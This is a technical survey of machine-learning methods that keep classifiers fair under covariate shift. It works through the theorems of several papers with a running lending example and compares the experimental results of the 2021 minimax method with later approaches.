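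The algorithm solves two nested games. In the outer game, the adversary raises the weights of records with large losses, and the learner responds with a classifier that is fair for all allowed weights. The inner game finds that classifier by repeatedly computing the weights that give the largest fairness gap. This gap contains ratios of weighted sums, so Mandal and colleagues fix each group's total weight, solve a linear program, and repeat this over a grid of totals. Rezaei and colleagues fix the group shares for the same reason.

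A theorem guarantees that the gap is at most 2τ under every weighting after a number of rounds proportional to n/τ², and that the loss is close to the minimum. As printed, that minimum is over all classifiers, fair or not. This cannot be right when fairness forces nearly identical decisions, so the minimum must be over fair classifiers only.

On most of the four datasets tested, the violation grew more slowly with κ than it did for three standard fairness methods, but accuracy on the original distribution fell by up to 5 to 10 percent. A lender with no information about its future applicants might accept that loss, but one that already has their features would be giving up accuracy to protect against many shifts that those features rule out.

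### Reweighting within a margin of error

*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021) treats the source as a selected part of the target population. If selection depends only on features and group, this is covariate shift, and the importance weight 1/r is the overall selection probability divided by the selection probability given a person's features and group. The lender estimates the second probability, and the adversary may choose any value within a fixed margin of the estimate. The classifier minimizes the largest weighted loss the adversary can cause, subject to a limit on the parity gap.

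A fixed margin gives the adversary the most freedom where source records are rare. With a margin of 0.05, the inverse probability can range from 1.8 to 2.2 when the estimated selection probability is 0.5, but from 6.7 to 20 when the estimate is 0.1.

True importance weights average 1 over the source, but the objective doesn't impose this condition. Losses are never negative, so without the fairness limit the adversary would give every record its largest allowed weight. The worst case would then be ordinary importance weighting with fixed, inflated weights.

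A bigger problem is that the adversary must also satisfy the fairness limit when it maximizes the loss, so it can choose only weights under which the current classifier is already fair. Du and Wu nevertheless write that their method guarantees fairness for every population within the margin.

Suppose the lender approves only applicants with steady incomes, who make up half of each group's source records. The lender estimates a selection probability of 0.5 for everybody, with a margin of 0.2. If group 0's true selection probabilities are 0.7 for steady incomes and 0.3 for irregular ones, only 30 percent of its target applicants have steady incomes, compared with 50 percent in the other group, so the parity gap is 0.2. These probabilities lie within the margin, but if the fairness limit is below 0.2, the adversary is not allowed to use them. Training therefore never includes the shift that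 makes the classifier unfair. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the classifier to be fair under every allowed weighting.

To make the problem tractable, Du and Wu replace the parity gap with the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary. Zero covariance does not imply parity. If four people in group 1 have distances of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four in group 0 have 1, 1, 1 and −3, both averages are zero, but the classifier approves one person in group 1 and three in group 0. In training, they replace the limit σ on the covariance with a penalty on the squared difference between the covariance and σ. This pulls the covariance toward σ instead of keeping its absolute value below σ, although the difference hardly matters when σ is tiny.

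One version of the method estimates selection probabilities by counting how often each kind of person occurs in the source and in the unlabelled target data. A theorem of Cortes and colleagues supplies the margin,

√[(ln 2k + ln(1/δ)) / (p₀N)],

where k is the number of distinct kinds in the source, p₀ is the probability of the rarest kind, N is the number of target records and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 100 kinds, a rarest kind that makes up 0.1 percent, 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.29. If every applicant is unique, as with 20 numerical features, p₀N is about 1 and the margin exceeds 1, so the estimates no longer restrict anything.

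The other version needs no target data. It divides the training records into clusters and assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same selection probability, which lies within some range of the overall probability. It is not possible to test either assumption with the source data alone.

### An adversary that chooses density ratios

*Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works with as few as 50 unlabelled target records. The adversary chooses the density ratio r, so the method does not estimate the two densities. The classifier minimizes an upper bound on the target loss.

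To derive the bound, let ℓ(x) be the classifier's expected log loss for people of kind x, with the group included in x. Under covariate shift ℓ is the same function in both populations, and if each population covers the other, weighting a target average by r gives the source average. So

L_trg − L_src = E_trg[(1 − r(x)) ℓ(x)].

The number 1 − r is never larger than exp(−r), and ℓ is never negative, which gives

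L_trg ≤ L_src + E_trg[exp(−r(x)) ℓ(x)].

The lender still can't compute ℓ on the target because it depends on the true probabilities. Havaldar and colleagues assume that, for both labels, the true probability is at most ε times the predicted one. Then ℓ(x) is at most ε times H(x), the entropy of the prediction, and

L_trg ≤ L_src + ε E_trg[exp(−r(x)) H(x)].

(The published proof brings in ε before it replaces 1 − r. That step fails where r is above 1, because multiplying a negative number by a larger one lowers it. Taking the steps in the order above repairs the proof.)

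Everything on the right-hand side can be computed except r and ε. The entropy term's weight is highest, at 1, where there are no source records, and close to 0 where they are plentiful. Minimizing this term makes the classifier more confident about people unlike those in the source data, whereas Liu and Ziebart's predictor becomes less confident about them.

### Two constraints on the ratios

The adversary chooses r to make the entropy term as large as possible, subject to

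E_trg[r(x)] = 1 and E_src[1/r(x)] = 1.

Both constraints follow from the definition of r, because the first average adds up the source density, the second adds up the target density, and each density sums to 1. In practice, a small neural network computes r from the classifier's internal representation of each person, and squared penalties enforce the constraints approximately.

Havaldar and colleagues write that this drives the weights toward the true ratios. The constraints alone cannot do so, since a ratio of 1 for everybody always satisfies them. In group 0 of the lender's example, exactly two pairs of ratios satisfy the constraints, the true pair (2.5 for steady incomes and 0.625 for irregular ones) and the pair 1 and 1. The adversary picks the true pair there because it gives the larger entropy term. With three or more kinds of applicant, infinitely many ratios usually fit, and the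 adversary picks those that are low where predictions are uncertain, whether or not source data are scarce there. The bound still holds if the constraints are exact, because the true ratios are then among the adversary's options and its maximum is at least as large as the true entropy term.

### Does lower variance mean lower target loss?

The main theoretical claim is that the new objective avoids the high variance of importance weighting. Two theorems support this for a finite list of candidate classifiers, losses between 0 and 1, and exactly known ratios. The sampling error of importance weighting depends on the largest weight and the variance of the weights, while that of the new objective depends on neither because exp(−r) never exceeds 1.

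The sampling error that the theorem allows does depend on the number of target records. With 1,000 candidate classifiers, 1,000 source records, 50 target records, a 5 percent chance of failure and an entropy term with weight 1, it is about 2.05, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. For importance weighting with a largest weight of 20 and a variance of 15, the allowed error is 0.68. Both theorems assume the ratios are known, so they leave out the target data that importance weighting would need to estimate them.

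The theorems also concern different quantities. Importance weighting estimates the target loss itself, while the new objective estimates an upper bound, and more data do not bring that bound closer to the target loss. The lender's example shows the distance with exact ratios, unlimited data and an entropy weight of 1. All figures are for group 0:

| Predictor | Steady | Irregular | Source loss | Objective | Target loss |
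|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.587 | 0.883 | 0.638 |
| Minimizer of the objective | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.632 | 0.861 | 0.711 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.001 | 0.693 |

Optimizing the objective selects a predictor that gives people with irregular incomes a 0.21 chance of repaying when their true chance is 0.4. On the target, that predictor does worse than a coin flip. Ordinary training on the source, with no correction, would have found the true probabilities.

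The cause is ε, which is at least 1 for any predictor because the true and predicted probabilities both sum to 1, and equals 1 only if the predictions are exactly right. For the second predictor, ε is 0.4/0.21, or about 1.9, which raises the valid bound to 1.06. Training does not account for this increase because it uses a fixed ε. As predictions approach 0 or 1, the entropy shrinks while the true ε grows.

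The experimental settings depart further from the theorem. Havaldar and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of 1 on one dataset and of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on the other three. The theorem does not guarantee that the objective is an upper bound on the target loss when the weight is below 1. To justify the assumption about ε, they compared a classifier trained on the source with one trained on labelled target data, which stood in for the true probabilities. The ratio of the two predictions stayed below 5 apart from at most four outliers in each comparison. But with ε = 5, the bound for the first predictor in the table would be 2.07, three times the loss from always predicting a probability of one half.

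The method may still classify well. At a cut-off of 0.5, the first two predictors in the table make the same decisions, and confident predictions can help when the target data fall into well-separated clusters. But if the method succeeds in experiments, the variance theorem does not explain why.

### Bringing the groups' representations together

For fairness, the method splits the classifier into an encoder, which turns each person's features into a list of numbers, and a final part that predicts from those numbers. Neither part uses the person's group. The method penalizes the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' encoded target records. Here, that is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to match the other.

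If the distance is zero, any final part gives both groups the same approval rate. The penalty needs no labels, but it enforces demographic parity, while the experiments mostly measured equalized odds. If income were the lender's only feature, the encoder could match the groups only by making steady and irregular incomes indistinguishable. With more features, it might encode 30 of group 0's 80 applicants with irregular incomes as if their incomes were steady. The lender would then approve 50 people in each group, but the true positive rate would be 28/48 = 0.58 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1.

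The method measures the fairness penalty directly on the target sample. The adversary doesn't affect this penalty, so the method doesn't search for a worst case of fairness. If the sample has 25 people from each group and approval rates are near one half, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### When only one group changes

Havaldar and colleagues also define asymmetric covariate shift, in which the distribution of features changes in one group and stays the same in the other. The lender example fits, since only group 0's incomes changed. According to the paper, this happens when the training data cover one group thoroughly and the other only in part. Its example is online advertising, where large businesses dominate the training data, so the shift is much bigger for small advertisers.

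Representation matching can fail under this kind of shift. Suppose only group 0's distribution shifts. To match the groups on the target, the encoder places group 0's new applicants where group 1's applicants are. The labelled source records in that region belong almost entirely to group 1, because group 0's old applicants looked different and the encoder may put them elsewhere. The final part of the classifier therefore learns a rule from group 1's labels and applies it to group 0. If the best rules for the two groups differ, group 0 has a high error rate even though the representations match perfectly.

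The proposed remedy is the weighted entropy term, which is largest for the people who moved. In an ablation under asymmetric shift, adding it cut the error from 35.9 to 31.9 percent on the Drug data but only from 28.6 to 27.6 percent on Arrhythmia, where the standard deviation between runs was about three points. It is not obvious why the term should help. Suppose the classifier has learned from group 1 that people with a certain representation repay with probability 0.8, but group 0's new applicants with that representation repay with probability 0.3. Lowering entropy moves the prediction from 0.8 toward 1, farther from 0.3. The entropy term does not use labels, so it can correct the error only if moving the decision boundary away from the new applicants happens to put them on the right side.

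### Moving people's features

The adversaries so far change how common each kind of person is. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use one that changes the people's features instead. Their aim is to audit a finished classifier rather than to train one. They call a classifier distributionally fair at level ε if

sup over Q in B_δ of |D(Q)| ≤ ε,

where D(Q) is the fairness gap in population Q, and B_δ contains every population within Wasserstein distance δ of the sample. (This ε is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the factor in the previous method.) The definition covers demographic parity, equalized opportunity and equalized odds, and it limits the gap in both directions. The classifier makes yes-or-no decisions without using the group.

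Changing a person's group or label has infinite cost, so every population in B_δ has the same share of each combination of group and label. Only the features within each combination can differ. As with the group-rate constraint, the fixed shares make the gap linear in what the adversary controls.

Suppose the adversary can move each person by at most δ. To raise group 1's true positive rate as far as possible above group 0's, it moves group 1's rejected repayers who are within δ of the decision boundary to the approved side, and group 0's approved repayers who are within δ of it to the rejected side. For example, suppose each group has 60 repayers and the lender approves 40 in each group. If 6 rejected repayers in group 1 and 9 approved repayers in group 0 are within δ of the boundary, the gap grows from zero to 6/60 + 9/60 = 0.25. Small groups are the most exposed. If group 0's repayers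 make up 5 percent of the population, moving 1 percent of the population across the boundary can change their true positive rate by 20 percentage points.

A looser version instead limits the average, over all people, of the distance moved raised to a chosen exponent. The adversary then has a total budget, which it uses where each unit increases the gap most. With 1,000 records, an exponent of 2 and δ = 0.01, the budget is 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1. Moving someone by 0.05 uses 0.0025 of the budget, so the adversary can move 40 people who are that far from the boundary across it, although none of them could cross under the stricter rule. The algorithm computes every record's distance to the boundary, which is the hard step for a neural network, then sorts the records by gain per unit of budget and goes down the list until the budget runs out.

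How fast the worst case improves as the radius δ shrinks depends on whether there are people right at the boundary. If there are, and the exponent is 2, the extra gap shrinks roughly as δ^(2/3), so cutting δ to one eighth still leaves about a quarter of the extra gap.

Under the finite-sample theorem, the worst-case gap around the sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap in the population that the sample came from. The number of records N must exceed both α²/δ², where α depends on the size and dimension of the model's parameter space, and a second limit that doesn't depend on δ. The theorem protects against sampling error but not against a shift. A companion result limits how overcautious the audit can be: the worst case around the sample is no larger than the worst case around the true population at a radius of δ + α/√N. Ehyaei and colleagues add that a lender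 can use this larger radius around the sample to cover every population within δ of the true one. That would be the most useful guarantee, but it reverses the inequality they state.

Their measurements show why an audit needs some allowance for error. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from each dataset and computed the gaps, once with a classifier retrained on every sample and once with a fixed classifier. The gaps varied widely in both cases, especially on HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit lines. They also trained 10,000 support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from both classes) on such samples from HELOC. With δ = 0.01, the worst-case gap typically exceeded the gap on the full dataset. The samples came from that same dataset, so this test includes no distribution shift.

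This certificate is of little use to a lender facing covariate shift. In the running example, group 0's repayment rate fell from 60 to 48 percent because fewer applicants had steady incomes. Every distribution in the ball has the original repayment rates, so the ball does not contain the target population at any radius. The certificate is better suited to changes in measurement, such as when a credit bureau starts computing its score slightly differently while the borrowers and their repayments stay the same.

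### Changing only the groups' shares

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* defines a classifier as fair if its predictions stay stable under a chosen class of changes to the population. If the changes move each person's features slightly, this is individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. For group fairness, only the groups' shares change. Let π be group 1's share of the population, and let r₁ and r₀ be the groups' approval rates. The overall approval rate is

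r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀),

which is the same for every π exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity. The parity gap is the slope of this line. If π is instead group 1's share of the truly positive people, the same formula with true positive rates gives the overall true positive rate, and the slope is the fairness gap D. With the lender's target rates of 2/3 and 1/3, the overall true positive rate rises from 0.43 to 0.53 as group 1 goes from 30 to 60 percent of the repayers.

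Changes in group shares cannot create or remove a gap between the groups, so the method's contribution is control over the overall rate. It trains 30 logistic regressions on versions of the source data with different group shares, then mixes their predictions to keep the overall rate close to a target t on average over a range of shares. If the rate's root mean square distance from t is at most 0.02, with shares spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent, the theorem bounds the distance at any share in that range by about 0.055 and the fairness gap by about 0.087, before sampling error.

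Restricting the adversary to changing group shares has an advantage over letting it choose from a general ball of populations. If group 1 makes up 20 percent of the source, a ball that covers every share from 10 to 90 percent needs a Kullback–Leibler radius of 1.15. A ball that large also contains populations with very different features and repayment rates, and those differences, rather than the groups' shares, determine its worst case.

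In the experiments on Adult and COMPAS, the mixture stayed closer to the target rate than any competitor did, but on Adult under demographic parity it lost more accuracy than they did to reach a low gap. It again stayed closest to the target rate when trained on data from California and tested on data from eleven other states. The rate still varied somewhat, since the states differ in more than their racial composition.

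The paper acknowledges as a limitation that its method solves a tractable surrogate instead of the original problem. The method considers only mixtures of the trained models and minimizes the average of their separate losses, which can be well above the loss of the mixture. For someone who repays with probability 0.5, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 each have an expected squared error of 0.34, while their equal mixture, 0.5, has an error of 0.25. Because the surrogate uses 0.34, the method may reject a good mixture.

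### The adversaries side by side

A lender whose applicants' incomes change needs protection for a gap that depends on both features and unknown labels. Only the adversary of Rezaei and colleagues chooses labels for the actual target applicants, but it does not search for the largest gap. The methods that do search for the largest gap use no target data:

| Method | What may change | Target data used | Does it protect fairness in the worst case? |
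|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Labels of the target population | Unlabelled records | Only through the sum of the loss and the signed gap |
| Mandal and colleagues | Weights of the training records | None | Yes, for every allowed weighting |
| Du and Wu | Selection probabilities, within a margin | Unlabelled records or none | No, because the fairness limit also restricts the adversary |
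| Havaldar and colleagues | Density ratios | As few as 50 unlabelled records | No, the ratios affect only the entropy term |
| Ehyaei and colleagues | Features, with groups and labels fixed | None | Yes, in both directions, within the chosen radius |
| *Distributional Stability* | The groups' shares | None | The gap cannot change, and the method also limits drift in the overall rate |

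## How the method has performed in experiments

At least three studies have tested the 2021 method. Rezaei and colleagues found it the fairest of seven methods in most of their tests, but it ranked below the newly proposed methods in two later studies.

### The 2021 experiments

Rezaei and colleagues used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Groups by | Records | Features | Records per sample |
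|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending | Race | 6,167 | 10 | 2,467 |
| German | Tell good credit from bad | Gender | 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Drug | Classify drug users | Race | 1,885 | 11 | 754 |
| Arrhythmia | Detect an irregular heartbeat | Gender | 452 | 279 | 181 |

They created every shift as they did for the German data, by sampling along the first principal component after standardizing the numerical features. They drew 40 percent of the records as the source, weighting each by a bell curve along that component. They then drew the target, another 40 percent of the dataset, from the remaining records, with weights from a bell curve centred on the overall mean. In the mildest setting, the two curves were identical. In the other two, the source curve was centred 1 or 1.5 units above the mean and was two or three times as narrow. The source then took many of the records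 above the mean, which shifted the target below it.

The charts in Memarrast's thesis give the means and standard deviations of the samples. Under the strongest shift, the source and target means were 1.01 apart on COMPAS, 1.81 on German, 2.23 on Drug and 2.48 on Arrhythmia. The target variance was also 2.6 times the source variance on Drug and 5.1 times on Arrhythmia. For Gaussians, importance weighting loses its guarantee once the target variance reaches twice the source variance, so a different method is most needed on these two datasets.

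The experiments compared the method with six baselines. Ordinary logistic regression, importance-weighted logistic regression and Liu and Ziebart's predictor do not account for fairness. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and the 2020 truncated classifier account for fairness but not for the shift. The truncated classifier with importance weights is the most direct comparison because it is the only baseline that accounts for both.

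Rezaei and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times per setting and reported the average error on the target and average absolute gap in true positive rates. They computed both with the target's true labels, which the method did not use in training.

### Results by dataset

The results exist in two versions that don't agree. One is the preprint by Rezaei and colleagues. The other is in the thesis of Memarrast, a co-author who helped prepare the datasets and ran baselines, and who presents the published paper as part of a chapter:

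| Dataset | Preprint | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Lowest gap, and lowest error as the shift grows | Lowest gap, but higher loss than Liu and Ziebart's predictor and the truncated classifier |
| German | Lowest gap, competitive error | Lowest gap, competitive error |
| Drug | Large gap at first, then the lowest, with error as low as the best baselines | Larger gap than post-processing at first, then the lowest gap and the lowest error |
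| Arrhythmia | Lowest gap, slightly higher error | Lowest gap, slightly higher error |
| Settings with the lowest gap | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Neither version explains the change. For someone choosing a method, the COMPAS error matters more than the count, because the versions disagree on whether fairness on COMPAS comes with higher error. The preprint adds that in four of the ten settings where the method won, it also matched or beat the best baseline on error.

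The COMPAS result is also weak because, at the larger shifts, training consistently selected a penalty weight μ close to zero. With μ at zero, the game is the same as Liu and Ziebart's, which has no fairness penalty, so the penalty contributed almost nothing to the small gap. The truncated classifier, which doesn't correct for the shift, also came very close to the 2021 method. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the shift they created happened to favour fairness. These settings show that the search for μ can leave a classifier almost unchanged when it needs little correction, but not that the method can correct an unfair one.

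German credit is a better test, because most baselines' gaps grew with the shift while the 2021 method's gap stayed near zero. Among the baselines, only Liu and Ziebart's predictor had a gap that didn't grow, although nothing in its training concerns fairness. This may be partly because it moves everyone's predicted probability toward 0.5 where source data are scarce. If the lender approves applicants at random with those probabilities, both groups' true positive rates also move toward 0.5. The differences in error were small, and in the thesis the error axis for the strongest shift runs only from 0.22 to 0.27.

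On the Drug dataset, the method did best at the larger shifts, as it should in theory, with the lowest fairness gap and an error at least as low as that of the best baselines. The error axis for this dataset runs from 0.15 to 0.55, so choosing the wrong method could increase the error considerably. Under the mildest shift, where there was little to correct, the method did worse than plain post-processing, and its results depended heavily on how accurate the density ratios were.

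The Arrhythmia dataset has more features than the source has records. If 181 of the 279 features are linearly independent across those records, exact feature matching forces the adversary to reproduce every source patient's observed label. The result then depends largely on how much regularization loosens the matching, and Rezaei and colleagues chose the regularization as if there were no shift.

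If the four fairness methods were equally good and the twelve settings were independent, a method named in advance would have the lowest gap in ten or more settings about once in 27,000 tries. The settings aren't independent, since each dataset supplies three of them, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the method's results. The experiments are good evidence that the method reduces the gap when covariate shift holds and the lender has at least a few hundred unlabelled target records. They are much weaker evidence about how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

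### A test with fifty unlabelled records

Havaldar and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2023. They kept Drug and Arrhythmia but replaced the other two datasets with a small version of Adult (2,213 records, 97 features) and with Communities and Crime. Each of the 2,185 records in Communities and Crime represents a community, the task is to identify communities with high rates of violent crime, and the groups depend on whether most residents are white. They ran every method 50 times, gave each method only 50 unlabelled target records in the main experiments, and measured equalized odds instead of equalized opportunity.

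They describe the 2021 method as "consistently worse across the board" and blame its need to estimate two densities. For Adult they also published figures, with the difference in accuracy between men and women as the fairness measure:

| Method | Error | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Havaldar and colleagues | 14.8% | 3.0 |
| Neural network with no correction | 17.7% | 5.8 |
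| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Importance weighting, first version | 19.4% | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting, second version | 20.8% | 4.4 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 22.5% | 6.1 |
| The 2021 method | 33.6% | 11.9 |
| Rescaling features to the target | 63.4% | 11.1 |

(Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against an opponent that tries to guess each person's group. The two versions of importance weighting estimate the weights with different loss functions.)

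The 2021 method made almost twice as many errors as a network that ignores both the shift and fairness. Rescaling the features produced far more errors than the 2021 method did.

The method of Havaldar and colleagues, which pairs a weighted entropy term with a penalty that makes the groups' representations alike, had these results under the same shift (standard deviations over the 50 runs in brackets):

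| Dataset | Error | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.8% (1.3) | 0.075 (0.030) |
| Arrhythmia | 29.7% (3.5) | 0.077 (0.036) |
| Communities and Crime | 34.5% (3.7) | 0.328 (0.073) |
| Drug | 32.9% (0.1) | 0.002 (0.004) |

The Adult result is clearly good. The gap on Communities and Crime is too large to call the classifier fair. The Drug result looks excellent, but a classifier that gives nearly everybody the same label would produce a similar result. It would have almost no gap, because both groups would get nearly the same decisions, and its error would hardly vary between runs, because it would roughly equal the share of people whose true label is the other one. Havaldar and colleagues don't report how many people received each label, so this remains a suspicion.

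### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Drug and Arrhythmia, so the choice of data can't be the whole explanation. One difference is the number of target records, which fell from 754 and 181 to 50. The 2021 method needs those records to estimate the target density, the group shares and the group multipliers. With 25 people per group, a group's estimated share of positives would have a standard error of up to ten percentage points even if the lender knew the labels. Havaldar and colleagues varied the number of target records on Adult and found that the 2021 method's error fell as the number rose, but the method still did worse than theirs at every number they tried.

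The shift itself probably matters more. To build the target, Havaldar and colleagues gave each record the weight exp(γ(c − b)), where c is the record's value on the first principal component, b is the component's 60th percentile and γ was 10. Because b is the same for every record, it doesn't affect their relative chances of selection, but γ determines how strongly those chances depend on c. With γ at 10, a record whose c is 0.5 higher is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely to enter the target at each draw.

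On standardized data, the first principal component has a standard deviation of at least 1, because it varies at least as much as any single feature. If the component were Gaussian with a standard deviation of exactly 1, roughly 95 percent of the target would come from the top 40 percent of the component's values, and the source would come almost entirely from the bottom 60 percent. The two populations barely overlap, although Havaldar and colleagues call this a medium shift.

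That is close to the worst case for the 2021 method, even with perfect density estimates. Where the source has no records, the density ratio is zero and the prediction depends only on a person's group, so the method can't tell likely positives from likely negatives in most of the target. The uncorrected network extends its learned rule into the empty region, which is risky in general but worked on Adult, where its error was 17.7 percent. Liu and Ziebart's predictor had done worse than ordinary logistic regression on the nursery data for the same reason. Poor density estimation may well have hurt the 2021 method, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the cautious predictions it makes by design.

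The fairness measures also differ. Havaldar and colleagues list the 2021 method as optimizing equalized odds, but Rezaei and colleagues had tested it only for equalized opportunity. A version trained for equalized opportunity does not limit the gap in false positive rates, so it would be at a disadvantage under equalized odds, the stricter measure.

In each study, the researchers who ran the comparison had designed the winning method. Havaldar and colleagues did search over settings for the 2021 method and report its best results, but researchers know their own method's weak points and choose conditions that suit it, often without intending to. The two studies suggest that the 2021 method can work with hundreds of target records and a shift that leaves substantial overlap, but that it is not safe to rely on with 50 records and almost no overlap.

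### What artificial shifts on small tables cannot show

Both studies created their shifts by selecting records without looking at the labels, so covariate shift holds by design, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore test how a method performs when its central assumption holds, but not how often it holds or how badly the method fails when repayment probabilities change. Source and target data also come from the same years and institutions, with features recorded in the same way. A lender can't count on any of these conditions if its credit bureau revises its scores or it expands into another country.

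A shift along the first principal component also suits the 2021 method's density estimates. As the results on COMPAS showed, a shift along an arbitrary direction may have little to do with fairness, or may even improve it.

Small test samples make the measured gaps imprecise. If half of the 181 target records in Arrhythmia are positive and the groups are equal in size, each group has about 45 positive patients. A classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions with a true positive rate of exactly 0.7 in both groups would then show an average absolute gap of about 0.08 by chance alone. In the thesis, the gap axis for the mildest shift on this dataset runs from 0.02 to 0.16. If all methods were tested on the same samples, their ranking is more reliable than the size of any single gap, but a reported gap of a few points is not a reliable measurement of the true gap. Ehyaei and colleagues found large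 variation even in samples of 1,000.

Repeating the draw ten times doesn't fully solve this. Two random samples that each contain 40 percent of a dataset share about 40 percent of their records, and more if both favour the same region. With this overlap, the confidence intervals show how much results would vary across repeated draws from the same dataset. They are too narrow to show how much results would vary with new patients or applicants.

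### Natural shifts

According to Barrainkua and colleagues, most real shifts are compound, meaning several parts of the distribution change at once, but many papers in this field still test on artificial shifts. Datasets with natural shifts have existed for some time. The American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, provides 255 datasets for each prediction task, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. MIMIC-III has records from five kinds of intensive care unit in one Boston hospital, with different patients in each. In 2021, Rezaei and colleagues themselves named naturally shifted data as an important next step.

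In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) included the 2021 method in a test under natural distribution shift. They trained classifiers to predict high income on census data from California, Texas, Utah or Virginia and tested them on all 50 states, with gender as the group and equalized opportunity as the fairness measure. Their own method uses no target data. It measures how strongly decisions depend on the group with a number ρ, and lets an adversary worsen that dependence within a radius ε. The version they tested here adds the worst case, (√ρ + ε)², to the training loss as a penalty.

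The paper reports that this method kept the best combination of accuracy and fairness across the states, whichever of the four training states was used. It beat the 2021 method, among others, but the 2021 method's results appear only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. For each method, the chart shows only the middle half of the states, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so it leaves out the dozen or so states where the classifier was least fair.

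It is also unclear how the experiment applied the 2021 method. The method's density ratios, group shares and penalty weight all depend on the target, so a proper test would need a separate classifier for each of the 50 states. The main text describes only training on a single state and testing on all of them. If the same classifier was used for every state, the test left out the adaptation that defines the method. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the 2021 method.

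In the same paper, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also measured the effect of natural drift with four groups defined by race and gender. They trained every method on Californian data until its gap was 0.02. Across 50 test datasets, the average gap of the four methods without protection against shift rose to between 0.05 and 0.13. The fairest version of their own method reached 0.035 with an accuracy of 69.7 percent, compared with 0.051 and 70.2 percent for the best unprotected method. They did not include the 2021 method, which they tested only with two groups. A small gap in the training state did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere. Of the four training states in the first test, Virginia started with the smallest gap and Utah with the largest, yet classifiers trained on Utah data were fairer in other states than those trained on Virginia data.

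In the census data of Chen and colleagues, differences between states resembled covariate shift, while changes between years looked more like label shift. Because the 2021 method assumes covariate shift, a test across states would be easier for it than a test across years. Across years, retraining under the wrong assumption could create a fairness gap that a fixed classifier would not have had. Nobody seems to have run the 2021 method on such data.

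No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include the method. But Segovia-Martín and colleagues tested the minimax game without its fairness component on a natural shift, using newsgroup posts from different periods. It made far more errors than their double-weighted version.
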